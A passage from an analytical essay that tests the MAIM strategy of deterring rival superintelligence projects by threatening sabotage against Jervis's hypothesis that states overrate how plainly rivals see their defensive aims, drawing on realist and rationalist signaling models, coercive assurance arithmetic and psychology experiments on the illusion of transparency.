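Hypothesis 12 would describe the advocates of MAIM if they relied on rivals to see that the threat was defensive, but their central claim does not depend on this. A Chinese official who thinks Americans are greedy and ruthless has, if anything, more reason to expect them to sabotage a Chinese bid for dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), restates the argument as three claims. The first, about what China will expect to happen to it, concerns China's fear of an American superintelligence. That fear could be strong whatever China thought of the motive behind an American threat.

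The advocates also imagined the other side's fear, which Butterfield thought frightened people found very hard to do. When Hendrycks and colleagues introduced the strategy to American readers in Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they first described the United States threatening a Chinese project that was close to superintelligence, then wrote that they would expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to respond similarly to an American one. By contrast, Stokes's proposal, as Wilkins reported it, was about American preparations against China.

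Hendrycks and Khoja also made clear that foreign governments might not believe American promises. They wrote that Russia would not be reassured by promises that the United States would use a superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. On this point they avoided the mistake Jervis described, because they did not expect Russia to recognize peaceful American intentions.

But if Moscow will not believe what Washington says about its own superintelligence, it may also not believe that American sabotage would stop once a dangerous Russian project had stopped. A defender of MAIM could answer that the promise to stop sabotage requires less trust, because a state that wrongly trusted the owner of a superintelligence could lose everything, while one that wrongly trusted a saboteur might lose some data centers and would still have its nuclear weapons. That seems right as long as the state could also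 sabotage the other side's project. If it couldn't, giving up its own project would leave it facing the monopoly it feared.

The paper devotes a good deal of attention to how to communicate a threat, which would probably get little space if its writers thought the meaning was obvious. It calls for talks between states to clarify red lines, and for a clear escalation ladder. In a comment below Wildeford and Delaney's essay, someone writing as one of the paper's authors added that official talks, unofficial talks and confidence-building measures could limit misunderstandings. Most of this communication concerns which projects would provoke sabotage and how far the sabotage might go, so it could make a threat's conditions much clearer while leaving the rival to guess the motive.

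Even the condition may be hard to convey. Wildeford and Delaney observed that low trust between the United States and China makes common knowledge harder to achieve, and that Washington might mistake a serious Chinese threat for a bluff.

Hendrycks and Khoja also thought that a red line could work without being precise. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival seems eager to test where that threshold lies. However, they rejected "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches human abilities) as too vague a 

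threshold, and they expected continuing dialogue to make the lines more precise over time.

Until the rule was clear, the rival's opinion of the threatening state's motive would matter more. A Chinese government that could not tell whether the rule forbade a larger data center would have to guess, and if it thought the United States wanted to hold China back, it would expect American officials to stretch the rule to cover whatever China built next.

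### Covert attacks and hardened data centers

The case is weaker when a state carries out its threat. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted each side's readiness to be common knowledge so that nobody would misread an act of sabotage. Yet they also recommended expanding cyberattack capabilities, and saw an advantage in attacks that leave few signs and cause little diplomatic trouble.

It is difficult to keep sabotage covert and also have it understood as a warning. If engineers blame a failed project on faulty equipment, their government learns nothing about red lines. If the government suspects sabotage but cannot identify the culprit, it may blame the wrong country. Even if it guesses the culprit correctly, it still has to work out whether the attack was a warning about a recursion or an attempt to slow down a competitor.

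Hendrycks and Khoja argued that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state no matter who might carry it out. This is plausible for a government deciding whether to start a forbidden project. But they also wrote that, if all other communication failed, early escalations would themselves signal to a rival that it had crossed a line. This works only if the rival notices the attack and connects it with the activity that provoked it. German and British bombing early in the Second World War failed as a signal of this kind.

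Jervis's criticism applies most strongly to what Hendrycks and Khoja wrote about hardening. They argued that if a rival hardened its project after milder sabotage, while refusing transparency and negotiation, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and could justifiably consider "sober next steps."

In context, the claim is narrower than it sounds. Hendrycks and Khoja had asked readers to suppose that the rival was pursuing superintelligence at all costs. If the rival's determination is a premise, the rival's hardening cannot confirm it. A real government would not know what the rival wanted and would look for evidence in the rival's behavior.

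A peaceful state that had just suffered sabotage would have good reason to protect its data centers and to refuse inspectors who might show the saboteur what to hit next, so neither response is reliable evidence of belligerence. Treating them as proof assumes that the rival knew it would be safe if it complied, which is the first step in the two-step error that Jervis described. Hendrycks and Khoja also listed the expense of hardening data centers as a benefit of the threat, because the rival would have less to spend on research. The threat would therefore push the rival toward behavior that would later be held against it.

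American proposals show that a state can have different reasons for such protection. Wildeford and Delaney mentioned hardening as one option if the United States refused to accept MAIM, and noted that such a strategy would keep open the possibility of a decisive American victory. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommended making the AI ecosystem more resilient to deter conflict and avoid disrupting American progress. The resulting construction might look much the same to Beijing.

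### Advantage or balance

When advocates describe MAIM to other Americans, they give foreign readers some reason to doubt that it is purely defensive. In the Time article, Hendrycks and colleagues called it a framework "designed to maintain strategic advantage, prevent escalation, and restrict the ambitions of rivals." They did not say whose advantage they meant, but their next sentence was about what the United States must make clear to its rivals. They also said that offense, or at least a credible threat of it, was "likely the best defense," and recommended stronger controls on chip exports and measures to keep America's competitive edge.

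Other statements have a similar mixture. On one of its pages, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded and directs, urged policymakers to adopt the strategy both "to ensure U.S. leadership" and to secure a beneficial future for the world. In the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, Hendrycks presented the ability to launch cyberattacks on data centers as a deterrent and a means of "maintaining stability."

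Writers addressing Americans will naturally stress what America would gain, and these writers were not speaking for the government. Their emphasis does not prove that they expected foreign readers to interpret it kindly, or that they considered foreign readers at all. But a Chinese analyst who read the Time article and concluded that MAIM was meant to keep the United States ahead would have taken its wording at face value.

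That wording is also hard to reconcile with Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that sabotage threats preserve a balance of power. If the United States is ahead when states stop short of superintelligence, stopping could preserve its lead. Wildeford and Delaney emphasized that the United States would give up the chance to use AI to make the world order more liberal and democratic, and they thought Washington might be unwilling to forgo a bid for dominance. Both points can be true, because a country can give up a monopoly and still hope to stay ahead. A Chinese government that saw both fear and ambition in an American sabotage threat might be reading it correctly.

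## The reply that distrust needs no misperception

A Chinese government could understand an American sabotage threat correctly and still fear it. If so, correcting the mistake Jervis described might do little to calm a rival. Several accounts of conflict between states explain such fear without that mistake, but they disagree about whether anything could relieve it.

### When intentions cannot be known

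Structural realists, including the political scientists John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato, explain conflict mainly by the absence of any authority above states. Rosato summarized the case in International Security's *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015). He argued that great powers cannot be confident about one another's intentions, by which he meant their plans for threatening or using force over the medium to long term. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know those plans, and they can lie if pressed.

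Governments might struggle to infer a rival's plans from its character, since even scholars with access to the archives still argue about whether Imperial Germany and the Soviet Union wanted security or dominance. Rosato added that the answer might not help, because a state that wants security may plan to get it by eliminating its rivals. If Chinese officials became convinced that Washington was acting purely out of fear, they would still have reason to worry, because the Americans could wreck Chinese data centers and would regard doing so as self-defense.

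Rosato thought behavior was no better a guide. Great powers rarely make deep cuts in their arms, because that would leave them vulnerable. They cannot prove good intentions by buying defensive weapons either, since they need a mix of weapons for many purposes. An aggressor may also act peacefully to lull its victims, and a peaceful state may act aggressively to scare off predators. Even a correct reading of intentions can go out of date, as Jervis had also noted. Rosato concluded that Washington and Beijing could do or say little to convince each other.

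On this view, empathy would change little. An American official who saw how a threat looked from Beijing would understand the Chinese reaction better but still could not prove that the United States would never attack.

Rosato's argument is still compatible with Hypothesis 12. If nobody can know a great power's intentions, a government that thinks rivals can see its own must be wrong. Realists and Jervis disagree about how much harm this error does. A realist would expect the rival to stay frightened even after the government had corrected its error. Jervis would reply that the government might at least stop treating the rival's fear as proof of hostility.

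The weaker part of the realist case is the step from uncertainty to relentless competition. Jervis argued that how much a state needs to worry about others depends on what it would lose by trusting them wrongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, neither Britain nor Austria could be sure what other states intended. Britain was protected by the sea and could wait for an aggressor to show its aims. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, had to act on its suspicions early, and it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' affairs. If superintelligence is as dangerous as Hendrycks and colleagues fear, every state would be in Austria's position, because it could lose its independence by trusting a rival wrongly.

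Cases in which great powers lowered their guard because they had come to trust each other would be evidence against the realists. Scholars have proposed several, including Britain and the United States during their "great rapprochement" and the superpowers at the end of the Cold War. In a later book, Rosato argued that the governments in these cases still mistrusted each other and struggled for advantage. His critics had already replied to his general argument in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (Glaser, Kydd and colleagues, 2015), an exchange in the journal that had published it. The critics also expect some mistrust, so evidence of it cannot settle the dispute. It matters more whether each government acted as if the other had the worst intentions.

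### What makes a peaceful gesture believable

Rationalists such as Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd accept that intentions are private but think behavior can reveal them. Glaser, in *Rational Theory of International Politics*, argued that a state's best strategy depends on its motives, its military means and what it knows about its adversary's motives. Kydd worked out how a state could show an adversary its motives by sending a costly signal, an act that a state with other motives would be unwilling to take.

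Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explained and tested Kydd's model. In the model, two states each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and each knows its own motives but not the other's. A security seeker likes mutual cooperation best, as in the "stag hunt," where hunters eat well if they all help to trap a stag, but any of them may chase a rabbit instead if he doubts the others. An expansionist, which Glaser called a "greedy" state, would rather exploit a partner that cooperates, as in the "prisoner's dilemma."

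In one version of the model, either kind of state gets 0 from mutual competition and −1 from cooperating while the other competes. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its partner, and an expansionist's payoffs for these two outcomes are reversed. If two states meet only once, an expansionist always competes. A security seeker should cooperate only if it thinks the other state is more likely than not to be a security seeker too.

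If it puts that chance at one-third, two security seekers would compete, although both would prefer to cooperate and neither has made an error. Officials may not even consider the better outcome. Jervis quoted a 1903 British army memo on railways near the Persian-Afghan border. The memo compared what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

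Kydd's solution is to add an earlier round with different stakes. Each state sees the other's choice in that round before choosing in the main one. The table uses the same payoffs to show the total each kind of state can expect over both rounds. It assumes that other security seekers cooperate in the first round and that every state takes such cooperation as proof of peaceful motives.

| First-round stakes, relative to the main round | Security seeker: cooperates first | Security seeker: competes first | Expansionist: cooperates first | Expansionist: competes first |
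|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 times as large | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.20 |
| Equal | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 times as large | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the first-round stakes are small, both kinds of state do better by cooperating. The expansionist gives up a little now for the chance to exploit a trusting partner later, so cooperation doesn't show which kind a state is. When the stakes are very large, neither kind risks cooperating. When they equal those of the main round, the security seeker cooperates and the expansionist competes, so their choices reveal which kind each is. With these payoffs and this level of trust, cooperation distinguishes the two kinds if the first-round stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the main round.

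Like a very small first round, a statement of peaceful intent fails because an expansionist would make one too. Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) extends the point to concessions with no military value, which an aggressor would readily offer. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, explained that a signal has to harm a dishonest sender. Honest states need not suffer that harm, since an inspection, for example, might do little damage to a state with nothing to hide and a great deal to one with a secret project.

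According to Kydd, security seekers can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other at first, but finding it may be hard. If the chance that the other state is a security seeker falls from one-third to one-tenth, the first-round stakes in this example must be between 20% and 25% of those in the main round. A government would need a very precise idea of its rival's fears and temptations to choose a gesture of the right size.

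Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. They paired the players at random and gave each one the payoffs of a security seeker or an expansionist. The players knew the chance that their partner was a security seeker, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. As the model predicts, cooperation was more informative about a player's type when it was riskier. Security seekers made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes but nearly 85% at the highest.

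The players cooperated much less than the model predicts, though. Pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate first-round stakes, but even then only a little over 40% of them did. The cooperation rate peaked at 54% when initial trust was high. When it was low, 60% to 80% of these pairs ended in conflict even at intermediate stakes.

Some players were more suspicious than the odds justified. Security seekers competed 43% of the time in conditions where they would have gained by cooperating first. Those who competed guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, against 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes concluded that realism is wrong about what rational states must do but may describe how some people behave. The behavior of students playing for small sums is weak evidence of how governments behave. The experiment also did not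 test Hypothesis 12, because players guessed their partner's motives, not how their partner saw them.

Rationalists can accept much of what Jervis said. In Kydd's 1997 model, an arms buildup gives other states good reason to be afraid even when nobody is biased, so their fear is not evidence of bias. But a government that believes its motives are already plain has no reason to send a costly signal to prove them. Jervis's Hypothesis 12 could therefore explain why security seekers fail to send signals that would work.

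The rationalist position would be hard to defend if security seekers often took risks of the right size and their rivals remained just as afraid. The experiment produced a mild version of that result. Yoder also identified obstacles that earlier models had left out. A rising state may cooperate only because it is still weak, so its good behavior now reveals little about what it will do once it is strong. That would be a serious problem if an intelligence recursion could make a state much more powerful within months.

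### What a private warning can reveal

A state can sometimes learn from what a rival says even when the rival risks nothing by saying it. In the fall of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied privately, and as delicately as it could, that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against German interests. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had moved no troops and made no public commitment. Yet from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria-Hungary.

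Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argued that Russia believed Germany's warning because it was dangerous to give. An offended Russia might have allied with France, Germany's great rival, and a German government that cared little about Austria would not have taken that risk. Trager compared this to a job interview in which experienced applicants become pilots and inexperienced ones become flight stewards. Inexperienced applicants have a reason to be honest, because if they lied they might have to fly the plane.

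Governments could use private warnings of this kind to tell a rival which AI projects they would sabotage, though such warnings mainly show resolve. Russia learned that Germany might fight for Austria, but not whether Germany's wider aims were peaceful.

Trager's mechanism also requires a sender who knows, as Bismarck did, that a threat can make an enemy. A government that expected its rival to recognize a threat as self-defense would think it was risking very little. If the rival assumed that the sender had weighed the danger of a breach and gone ahead anyway, it could conclude that the sender was much more determined, or more hostile, than it really was. Hypothesis 12 is compatible with Trager's account, but it implies that receivers may draw the wrong conclusion from a private threat. Trager's explanation would be less credible if such threats turned out to be just as convincing when the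 sender had nothing to fear from the reaction.

### Senders who know they are threatening

Bismarck understood how his message might look in Russia. Other governments may also know they frighten their rivals but decide they have no better choice. Van Evera separated three types of spiral, which differ in what, if anything, the sender gets wrong.

An American planner might predict that Beijing would see preparations for sabotage as aggression, but go ahead because he thought a Chinese superintelligence would be worse. He would fit the tragic type, in which the sender makes no mistake. Explaining the Chinese view to him would not change his mind, because he would already have taken it into account.

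In a second type, the sender threatens deliberately and wrongly expects the rival to become more compliant. Van Evera's examples include Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany and the American general Curtis LeMay. Van Evera thought such people needed to learn that threatened states are more likely to resist than to give in.

The third type comes from misjudging what the rival cares about. In 1950, American forces advanced toward the Yalu River, on China's border with Korea, and the US government failed to realize that China considered it vital to keep them away. This type is the closest of the three to Jervis's error, since a government that thinks its peaceful aims are obvious has no reason to think its rival sees it as a threat. Van Evera advised states to study how others see them and to stop sugarcoating their own history.

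The same deployment could begin any of these spirals, so historians have to find out what officials predicted beforehand. Hypothesis 12 does not apply to planners who expected the rival to be alarmed. Planners who were surprised by the alarm may have expected the rival to give in out of fear, which is a different mistake from expecting it to feel safe. If Acheson believed what he told the Senate about the North Atlantic Treaty, his remark suggests that he made the error Jervis describes.

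Someone who explains spirals as tragedies can therefore agree with Jervis that some threatening states misjudge how they look to rivals, but deny that this is the usual cause. That position would be hard to defend if records of many such conflicts showed that planners had expected their rivals to stay calm.

A state may even want to frighten its rival. Glaser noted that a state trying to make a rival change course might deliberately make the rival less secure, then promise to reduce the danger in return for compliance. This would not work if the rival thought the threat was harmless.

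### Whether a threat must look defensive to deter

Strategists can easily confuse reassurance with coercive assurance. Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula* explains that reassurance means telling another state that one intends it no harm. Coercive assurance is the narrower promise, made as part of a threat, not to harm a rival if it complies. A state that makes a threat cannot offer general reassurance, because it wants its rival to expect harm in some circumstances, but it needs the rival to believe the narrower promise.

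A simple calculation shows how firmly the rival has to believe it. Let p be the chance of attack that the target expects if it proceeds with the forbidden project, and q the chance it expects if it stops. Let L be its loss from an attack and G its gain from proceeding. If the target proceeds, its expected result is G − pL. If it stops, its expected result is −qL. Stopping is better when −qL is greater than G − pL, which rearranges to:

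(p − q)L > G

Suppose L is 100 and G is 20. If the target puts p at 0.6 and q at 0.1, it expects stopping to save it 50, which is more than the 20 it would give up, so it stops. If q is 0.5, stopping saves it only 10, so it proceeds. The target finds the threat equally believable in both cases, but in the second it doubts that complying will keep it safe. With these values of L, G and p, q has to be below 0.4 for the threat to work.

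The condition does not include the sender's motive, so a hostile image of the sender weakens the threat by raising q. The image can also raise p, and may even help the sender if p rises more than q. Suppose Chinese officials decided that the Americans were more ruthless than they had thought, and raised p from 0.6 to 0.9 and q from 0.1 to 0.3. Stopping would then save them 60 instead of 50. If they decided instead that Washington meant to cripple China whatever it did, q would move close to p, and no threat can deter when the two are equal, however severe the punishment.

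Measures that make a threat more credible can also raise q. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) examines this "assurance dilemma" through the Iranian nuclear negotiations. Suppose a target starts with p at 0.6 and q at 0.5, and the sender then develops better tools for sabotage. If p rises to 0.9 and q stays the same, the target will stop, because stopping now saves it 40. But if the tools also convince the target that an attack is likely whatever it does, and q rises to 0.8, stopping saves it only 10, as before, and its decision doesn't change.

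Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), found a similar pattern when they asked Americans about an imaginary dispute with China. Respondents who read about a more powerful China found its threats more credible but its assurances less credible. A record of Chinese restraint made the assurances more credible. Respondents were most willing to give in when they believed both the threat and the assurance. They were members of the public and faced no real danger, so the survey is better evidence of how people reason about threats than of what leaders do.

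Cebul and colleagues also discussed the cases of Iraq and Libya. In 2002 and 2003 the United States demanded that Saddam Hussein give up forbidden weapons but would not promise that he could stay in power if he did. The Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz had earlier complained to United Nations inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against attack whether it complied or not, "because the motivations are political." In his view, the sender's motive was a reason to expect a high q. Libya did dismantle its nuclear program after 2003. Its leaders had asked Washington more than once to promise that it would not try to overthrow them, and Washington had given its word. American forces nevertheless intervened against the same government in 2011, which gave later targets less reason to trust such assurances.

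The condition assumes that an attack would harm the target equally whether or not it had stopped its project. That may be wrong for AI, because a state that gave up its project could be easier to hurt. Suppose the harm from an attack would be 100 if the project continued but 200 if it stopped, with p at 0.6, q at 0.25 and G still at 20. The target would expect to lose 40 by proceeding and 50 by stopping, so it would proceed. If the harm were 100 in both cases, it would stop. Such a target would therefore need a more convincing assurance than the condition suggests.

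The error Jervis describes still matters on this account, because a sender who thinks its defensive motive is obvious will probably assume that q is low and do little to lower it. But the error would be harmless if the target had some other reason to expect safety after complying, such as its own ability to retaliate. The account would fail if targets often defied threats simply because they thought the sender was malicious, even when they expected compliance to keep them safe and had little to gain by proceeding.

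## Whether people and governments overrate how visible their aims are

Thirty years after Jervis proposed Hypothesis 12, psychologists ran experiments that come close to testing it. *The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) takes its title from their name for the tendency to overestimate how well others can read one's thoughts, feelings or aims. It reports three sets of studies. Liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies, and people who felt disgusted thought their disgust showed more than it did. The last set explored why bystanders hesitate to help in emergencies. A bystander who thinks his own alarm is obvious may take others' calm faces as a sign that they aren't worried. A government makes a similar mistake if it thinks its peaceful aims are obvious and so rules out fear as the reason for a rival's behavior.

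Jervis limited his hypothesis to actors who do not hide their intentions. That limit may be too narrow, because the liars were hiding something and still thought it showed. But a test in which people are trying to be understood is more relevant to a government that wants its purpose known.

### Negotiators who wanted to be understood

Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003), in *The illusion of transparency in negotiations*, ran such a test with 240 MBA students. Groups of six negotiated over whether to build a seaport off a fictional city. One student in each group represented the developer, Harborco, and the other five represented a federal agency, the state governor, labor unions, rival ports and environmentalists. They had to settle five issues, and each student earned points for the outcomes their party wanted. Their courses had taught them that hiding their priorities could lead to worse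 deals. When the researchers asked 22 other students who had just finished the same exercise, all said they had shared more than they had hidden.

The Harborco negotiators estimated how many of the other five negotiators could tell how important each issue was to Harborco. After the first vote, 20 minutes in, they overestimated this number for the issues in the middle of their ranking, but not for the most and least important ones. After the final vote, about an hour and a half in, they still overestimated it, now for their top four issues, including the most important one.

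This is the closest laboratory match to a state that wants its intentions known, but the match is loose. The other students had to work out what Harborco wanted most, which is more like identifying a threat's condition (what would satisfy the sender) than its motive. The negotiators were also competing for points, so they had some reason to keep secrets.

Vorauer and Claude studied something closer to motive in *Perceived Versus Actual Transparency of Goals in Negotiation* (1998). People working on a joint problem overestimated how well others could tell whether they mainly wanted to be fair, assertive or accommodating. As Van Boven and colleagues describe the experiment, however, the participants were exchanging notes with an invented partner whose replies the experimenters had written. Observers who were told a participant's goal gave estimates just as high as the participant's, which leaves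 the cause of the error unclear.

### Feeling exposed and knowing too much

Gilovich and his co-authors attributed the illusion to anchoring and adjustment. People asked how visible their feelings are start from their own vivid experience of them. They know that others cannot feel the same thing, so they lower their estimate, but not by enough.

The curse of knowledge, the tendency to project what one knows onto people who do not know it, could also lead people to overrate how visible their aims are, even when they don't feel they have revealed them. A negotiator who knows that he most wants the loan may find it hard to imagine someone who doesn't know that.

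Van Boven and his colleagues separated the two explanations in their third study. Twelve pairs of undergraduates played provosts at two campuses of one university. The "seller" had to shed 15 psychologists and the "buyer" could take them on. Each student had a confidential list of what every psychologist was worth. After negotiating, the students estimated the chance that their partner could identify the psychologists they themselves valued most and least. The researchers then showed each negotiator's confidential instructions to a different student, who therefore knew the negotiator's preferences without having experienced them. This observer watched a video of the negotiation and made the same estimate on the negotiator's behalf.

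| Preferences the partner had to identify | Negotiators' estimate | Informed observers' estimate | Partners' actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' most important | 70% | 53% | 50% |
| Sellers' most important | 59% | 51% | 39% |
| Average over most and least important | 64% | 56% | 47% |

On average, the observers guessed about 9 points too high and the negotiators about 17. Knowledge alone therefore seems to explain roughly half of the negotiators' error, and the feeling of having given something away seems to explain the rest. This split is approximate because there were so few pairs, and the observers overestimated for sellers but not for buyers.

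The part of the effect that comes from knowledge probably matters more for governments. Van Boven and colleagues traced the illusion proper to small reactions during a meeting, such as a blush or an averted gaze. Officials who communicate through speeches and deployments have few of these to worry about, but they know a great deal about their own reasons. They are closer to the people exchanging notes in Vorauer and Claude's experiment, and their position also fits Jervis's remark about the meetings that outsiders never attended.

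The seaport exercise did not clearly support another prediction of the anchoring account. If people start from what they feel, they should most overrate how visible their strongest concerns are. Yet after the first vote, the Harborco negotiators judged the visibility of their top issue about correctly. They may have announced that issue at the outset, in which case the others would have known it.

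### A moderate error, measured in small samples

In the first of the 2003 studies, 24 undergraduates negotiated how to divide eight psychologists between two campuses while trying to hide their preferences. At the end, they estimated a 72% chance that their partner could identify their most valuable psychologist, but only 58% of partners could. For the least valuable, the estimate was 76% and the true rate was 63%. Random guessing would have succeeded 12.5% of the time, so the partners had learned a lot, though less than the negotiators thought.

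An error of this size might not change a government's policy. In the earlier invented example, the sender overestimated the share of peaceful rivals who felt reassured by 55 points, which raised its estimate of hostility from 43% to 74%. If it had thought 72% felt reassured when 58% did, the error would have raised its estimate from 49% to 57%. The gap could be much wider between states, because trusting a foreign power is different from guessing a stranger's favorite psychologist, but the experiments do not show that it is.

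The studies are also small, with only 24 students making the key estimates in the first, 40 in the second and 24 in the third. The statistics for the first study imply a margin of error of almost 10 points on either side of the 14-point gap. Later experimenters had people read true and false memories aloud, and again the readers overestimated how many listeners would catch the lies. But when the experimenters made the task easier and let participants express degrees of doubt, people distinguished lies from true statements fairly well, so the size of the effect may depend on how researchers ask. Social and behavioral research also calls for some general caution, because when a large team repeated studies from 164 quantitative papers published between 2009 and 2018, only about half held up.

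Related errors make the basic finding more believable. Gilovich, Medvec and Savitsky (2000), in *The Spotlight Effect in Social Judgment*, asked people to wear a T-shirt with a flattering or embarrassing picture, and the wearers overestimated how many observers would remember it. A government could wrongly assume both that a rival noticed its conciliatory gesture and that the rival understood it.

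Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein (2000), in *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers*, studied whether people can judge how things look from a position they are not in. They gave coffee mugs to about half of 61 students. On average, the owners wanted $5.40 to sell, while the others would pay only $1.56. Owners guessed that buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers guessed that owners would accept $4.06, so each side thought the other's price was closer to its own than it was. Students who had already learned in class that owning a thing makes people value it more guessed no more accurately. In a second study, of 43 students, those offered $2 for an accurate guess did no better either. Samples this small could miss a modest improvement, and $2 is a small incentive. Still, the results give little reason to hope that officials would avoid the error if told about it.

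### Surveys of Americans and Chinese

Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran a survey experiment on the publics of the United States and China, the two countries most likely to threaten each other's AI projects. They found patterns of thought consistent with the security dilemma in both countries, and more strongly among the Chinese respondents. They also asked some respondents to consider the other side's perspective, which scholars had long recommended as a cure. Doing so changed which policies those respondents preferred, but often toward escalation.

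This makes sense if respondents already believed the other country had hostile aims. Someone who believes that Beijing is determined to expand and then tries to think like Beijing will imagine expansionist plans. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, interprets the results this way, noting that the same exercise made people more or less aggressive depending on what they already believed about the adversary.

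*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a later analysis of survey and experimental data from the two countries, found that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation, but little of the reduction came from changed views of the security dilemma. Nationalism predicted hawkish views more consistently. Casler and Groves's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* tested whether perspective-taking makes Americans more willing to cooperate internationally. According to Landau-Wells, it did so only for people with particular partisan leanings. Empathy therefore cannot be counted on to calm a rivalry, but the evidence does not show that it generally inflames one.

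In *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) tried other remedies in both countries, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded respondents of things that might make a rival seem less threatening, such as trade, nuclear weapons and the difference between offensive and defensive arms. One reminder was that the security dilemma is reciprocal, meaning that the other side feels threatened too. This is roughly the lesson a believer in Hypothesis 12 would want to teach, although a sentence or two in a survey is a weak way to teach it. None of the reminders easily reduced people's sense of threat.

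Such failures may arise partly because people can try to understand another's fear and still get it wrong. Landau-Wells asked half of 839 Americans why they found climate change or illegal immigration dangerous, and asked the other half to guess the reasons of people who were concerned about it. Guessers who also thought the issue dangerous did fairly well. Those who did not were less likely to give a plausible answer than someone answering at random. They had evidently tried, because their wrong answers were closer to the truth than random wrong answers, but they misunderstood the people they were describing. Thinking first about those people's emotions did not help.

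A government that regards its own threat as purely defensive is like the people in this study who saw no danger. It has to explain why others fear something it thinks no one needs to fear. The Americans in the study were judging fellow citizens who had no reason to deceive them, whereas a rival government may have one.

None of these surveys tests Hypothesis 12 directly. A direct test would compare what Americans think the Chinese believe about American motives with what the Chinese actually believe. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) had already published surveys that found large differences in how people in the two countries saw each side's basic traits. But an American who thinks his country is peaceful may know that many Chinese disagree, and if so he is not making Jervis's mistake.

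### Officials and their organizations

Most of the participants so far were students or ordinary citizens, which leaves open whether officials do better. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Kertzer combined 162 pairs of experimental results in which elites and members of the public had faced the same treatment, and found that the two groups differed less than political scientists usually suppose. In a 2018 experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon found that leaders differed a good deal in how credible they considered a signal. Their judgments varied with their general outlook on foreign policy, but little with their political or military experience.

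Perceptual biases also appear in records that officials did not write for researchers. *The Damocles Delusion* finds that people tend to see more threats when they feel their own country is powerful, drawing on surveys of Russian elites and internal American documents from the Cold War. This is a different error from the one Jervis described, but it is evidence against the idea that such biases disappear when officials deliberate in private.

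Elites can also misread others for reasons unrelated to their own feelings. Between 2004 and 2024, 4,852 American foreign policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public answered paired surveys. In *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (2026), Kertzer, Busby and colleagues report that the professionals thought the public was more isolationist than it was. They mostly relied on a stereotype of the public rather than projecting their own views onto it. If officials judge Beijing the same way, they may hold a fixed idea of what the Chinese think of America, and teaching them to allow for their own inside knowledge would not correct it.

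Governments have some means of correction that a student in a laboratory lacks, since they employ people who read the rival's newspapers, speak its language and know its officials. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College, Abbe (2026) distinguishes imagining a rival's perspective from seeking it out by gathering information that could prove one's assumptions wrong. She recommends red teaming, in which staff argue from the opponent's side, and slower decisions, since time pressure and fatigue push people toward snap judgments. She adds that the United States has repeatedly built up cultural expertise in wartime and then let it lapse.

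People may be more likely to overrate how visible their aims are when they judge quickly. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer found that intuition favors the deterrence model, while careful thought tends toward diplomacy. Their evidence included an experiment on time pressure and the language American officials used during the Cold War. Glaser observed that the deterrence model assumes that the rival knows the state making the threat has no greedy aims. An official who adopts the model in a hurry may accept that assumption without noticing.

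In the third negotiation experiment, observers who knew the seller's preferences overestimated how visible those preferences were, even though they had no stake in the negotiation. Analysts who have been briefed on why their government made a threat are in the same position. This suggests that a red team's members should also not have heard the government's reasons before they are shown the threat and asked what they make of it.

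Repeated contact may not stop people from overrating how visible their aims are. In the first of the 2003 studies, negotiators began with a fairly accurate idea of what their partners knew. Over about half an hour, the partners' accuracy in naming the least valuable psychologist rose from 50% to 63%, but the negotiators' estimate of it rose from 58% to 76%. The negotiators assumed that talking had conveyed more than it had. This result may not apply to diplomats who have dealt with each other for years, since they have far more chances to discover a misunderstanding than two strangers do. But it suggests that the number of meetings is a poor measure of how well each side understands the other.

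Groups do not reliably cancel out their members' errors. Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues tested three other biases in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (2022), including the tendency to value a proposal less because an adversary made it. Groups were as biased as individuals, whether or not they had a leader, and diverse groups did about as well as uniform ones. In a 2025 experiment, Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues found that groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did and revised that estimate less after receiving new information. A rival's leadership is also a group, so a reassuring signal that arrives after it has formed a first impression may change little.

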